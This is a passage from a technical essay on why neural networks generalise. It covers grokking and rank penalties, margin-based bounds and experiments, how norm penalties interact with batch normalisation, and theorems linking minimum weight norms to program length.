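The penalty produced the lowest ranks and smallest files, and the networks grokked. However, DeMoss and colleagues combined it with weight decay and random noise on the weights, and weight decay alone also led to grokking. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that low rank caused the grokking. Mehendale and Chopra found that limiting rank did not speed up grokking, which makes that explanation less likely.

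DeMoss and colleagues also put the file size K, in bits, into a generalisation bound:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2m).

The addition experiments used about 2,550 training examples. The last term is below 100% only if K is less than about 5,000 bits, roughly the length of a 100-word paragraph, and none of the networks were compressed that far.

### Setting the margin directly

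Farhang and colleagues fixed the value of a measure instead of penalising it. They scaled all inputs to the same length and used a squared loss with a chosen score as the target for the correct class and zero for the others. After every step, they rescaled each layer to a fixed Frobenius norm. Once the loss reaches zero, every training example has the chosen normalised margin.

Two networks were trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, one to output a score of 1 for true labels and the other a score of 100 for random labels. The random-label network had larger spectrally normalised margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, against 81% for the other network. Large normalised margins are therefore not enough for good generalisation.

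In a second experiment, two networks learned the same 500 correctly labelled digits with nearly equal margins, but one also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled digits. That network's test accuracy was 35%, and the other's was 81%. A margin bound based only on these norms and the 500 shared examples must hold for both networks, regardless of how they were trained. It therefore can't guarantee an error below 65%, even for the network whose error is 19%.

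Under ordinary conditions, the margin did seem to affect test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues varied the margin in two-layer networks by changing the size of the initial weights, by changing the target score without fixing the norms, and by controlling the normalised margin directly. When they plotted test accuracy against the normalised margin, the curves for the three methods nearly coincided. This is better evidence of a causal effect than a gain from a single penalty, because the three methods have different side effects.

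They explain both results by modelling infinitely wide networks as a Gaussian process. In this model, a network's score on a new example is a signal proportional to the margin, plus random noise that depends on the size of the weights. A larger normalised margin reduces the noise relative to the signal. Averaging 100 networks cuts the noise by a factor of ten, so it should help as much as a tenfold larger margin. In their experiments, averages of small-margin networks matched single networks with large margins.

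If this is right, the margin helps by reducing random variation between networks but does not control the signal. Extra random labels change the signal, which would explain why two networks with equal margins could differ so much. But the experiments used small sets of digits and fully connected networks, and nobody has shown that the three curves also coincide for a modern image classifier.

### Why a gain or its absence proves little

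A penalty changes the path of training as well as the measure. With batch normalisation, for example, halving a layer's weights leaves the function the same but doubles the gradient, because a given change in the weights is now twice as large relative to them. A gradient descent step is then twice as long and the weights are half as large, so the relative change is four times as great. In such a layer, a penalty on the norm acts partly as an increase in the learning rate, which can improve generalisation by itself.

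Two of the results above fit this explanation. In the 110-layer network, batch normalisation cancels the scale of every layer except the last, so normalising the spectral norms hardly restricts what the network can compute. The drop from 72.4% to 71.5% must therefore come from the last layer or from a change in optimisation. Yoshida and Miyato found that their penalised DenseNets generalised best but had the most sharply curved training loss. Halving the weights of a batch-normalised layer quadruples the curvature, so smaller weights alone may explain why the curvature was higher.

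Rescaling the layers can also lower a penalty on a sum of squared norms without changing any prediction, so a large drop in the penalty does not guarantee that the network has become simpler.

Similarly, a measure can be relevant even if penalizing it brings no gain, because ordinary training may already keep it low. For example, weight decay combined with Muon already limits every spectral norm, so adding a looser cap has no effect. Musat lists several other features of training that favour small weights, including early stopping, input noise and the choice of initial weights. A penalty can also be so strong that underfitting outweighs any benefit, as happened with the stable-rank limit on AlexNet.

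A convincing test would change one measure by several methods, compare the networks at equal training loss, and adjust the learning rate to cancel changes in the relative step size. Farhang and colleagues' margin experiments come closest to this. The results for spectral norms and stable rank show that penalizing them can be useful, especially with large batches, but these results are weak evidence for the theories that inspired the penalties.

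### The smallest weights that can compute a function

A separate theoretical argument for small weights starts from the idea that a function is simple if it has a short description. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) gives an informal version. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the average number of bits needed to record each one rises with the logarithm of their spread, so halving all the weights saves one bit per weight. But halving all the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms doesn't change any of its predictions, so needing fewer bits doesn't necessarily mean the function is simpler.

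It also assumes that precision stays the same. DeMoss and colleagues note that a weight between 0 and λ, recorded in steps of δ, can hold log₂(λ/δ) bits. With λ = 1 and δ = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits. Halving the range leaves 9 bits, while noise that hides differences smaller than 1/16 leaves only 4. With unlimited precision, a single weight between 0 and 1 could store a million bits in its digits.

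Musat's theorem therefore requires every weight to be a multiple of a fixed step δ and to stay below a fixed maximum. It covers transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and have unlimited working memory, so they can carry out any computation. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function. Among all such networks that compute the function, the smallest possible value of

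(|w₁|ᵖ + |w₂|ᵖ + …) / δᵖ

is approximately K/log₂K, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as K grows. For p = 2, the numerator is the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises.

The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the expression above, so if the expression equals N, the network has at most N nonzero weights. After removing units with no incoming weights, one can record the position of each remaining weight in about log₂N bits. The whole network then fits into a program of about N log₂N bits, plus a smaller term for the sizes of the weights.

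The second half turns a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights. A 4×4 block with exactly three nonzero entries has 560 possible patterns, enough to store 9 bits even if all three entries equal δ. In a much larger block, each nonzero weight can store close to log₂K bits. A small circuit reads the block entry by entry, and the rest of the network runs the program.

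Because the weights in the block are all 0 or δ, the result is the same for every p ≥ 1. But the approximation becomes accurate only for very long programs. For a program of one million bits, K/log₂K is about 50,000, while the block in Musat's construction has about 375,000 nonzero weights.

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves an exact result for a much smaller class of networks, which have two layers, weights of −1, 0 or 1, and inputs and outputs that are true or false. Each hidden unit computes whether one combination of conditions holds, such as "x₁ is true and x₂ is false", and the output unit computes whether any of the combinations holds. The network therefore represents a logical formula in disjunctive normal form. Each nonzero first-layer weight stands for one condition, so the smallest possible sum of squared first-layer weights for a given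 function equals the number of conditions in the shortest such formula for it.

The shortest formula for "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true" is "x₁ and not x₂, or x₂ and not x₁". It has four conditions, and the squares of the corresponding weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), sum to 4.

Which functions are simple depends on the architecture. Parity is true when an odd number of inputs are true, so a very short program can compute it by counting the true inputs. But its shortest formula for k inputs has k · 2^(k−1) conditions, which is 448 for seven inputs and 11,264 for eleven. A looped network of Musat's kind could compute parity for any number of inputs with the same modest weights, while the squared norm that Mingard's networks need more than doubles with each added input.

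### The weights that training finds

A trained network's norm can be far larger than the smallest norm with which that architecture can compute the same function, but never smaller. In Mingard's networks, the function "x₁ is true" needs only one condition, which gives a squared norm of 1. The longer formula "x₁ and x₂, or x₁ and not x₂" describes the same function but gives a squared norm of 4, the same as for "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true". A small norm therefore proves that a function is simple, in the sense that suits the architecture, but a simple function can also have a large norm.

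For ordinary weights, N can be much larger than the number of weights. The ten-layer example used earlier to compare bounds had 100,000 weights whose squares added up to 100. If a looped network had the same weights in steps of 0.001, N would be 100 million, a thousand times the number of weights. The leading term of Musat's generalisation bound would then require more than 600 million training examples. Listing each weight, at 11 bits for a value between −1 and 1, takes 1.1 million bits, so a bound based on the number of weights gives a much better guarantee here than one based on their size.

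Weight decay should bring the trained norm closer to the minimum. Musat proves that, for sufficiently complex tasks, the weights that minimise the loss plus a weight penalty compress the data about as well as the best short program does. But the penalty must have the right strength, which depends on the unknown length of the best description. The theorem also doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds these weights. Small random weights don't automatically favour short programs either. When Musat drew the weights of ever larger looped networks independently from one distribution, almost all the networks either had large norms or never produced any output.

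Mingard trained networks on functions of seven true-or-false inputs, using 16 to 96 of the 128 possible examples. Gradient descent doesn't work directly on weights limited to three values, so the main method was to try random changes and accept each one with a probability that depended on the error and the norm. Adding weight decay improved generalisation when the target had a short formula. It did not help with parity over many inputs, because the correct function needs larger weights than many wrong functions that fit the same examples.
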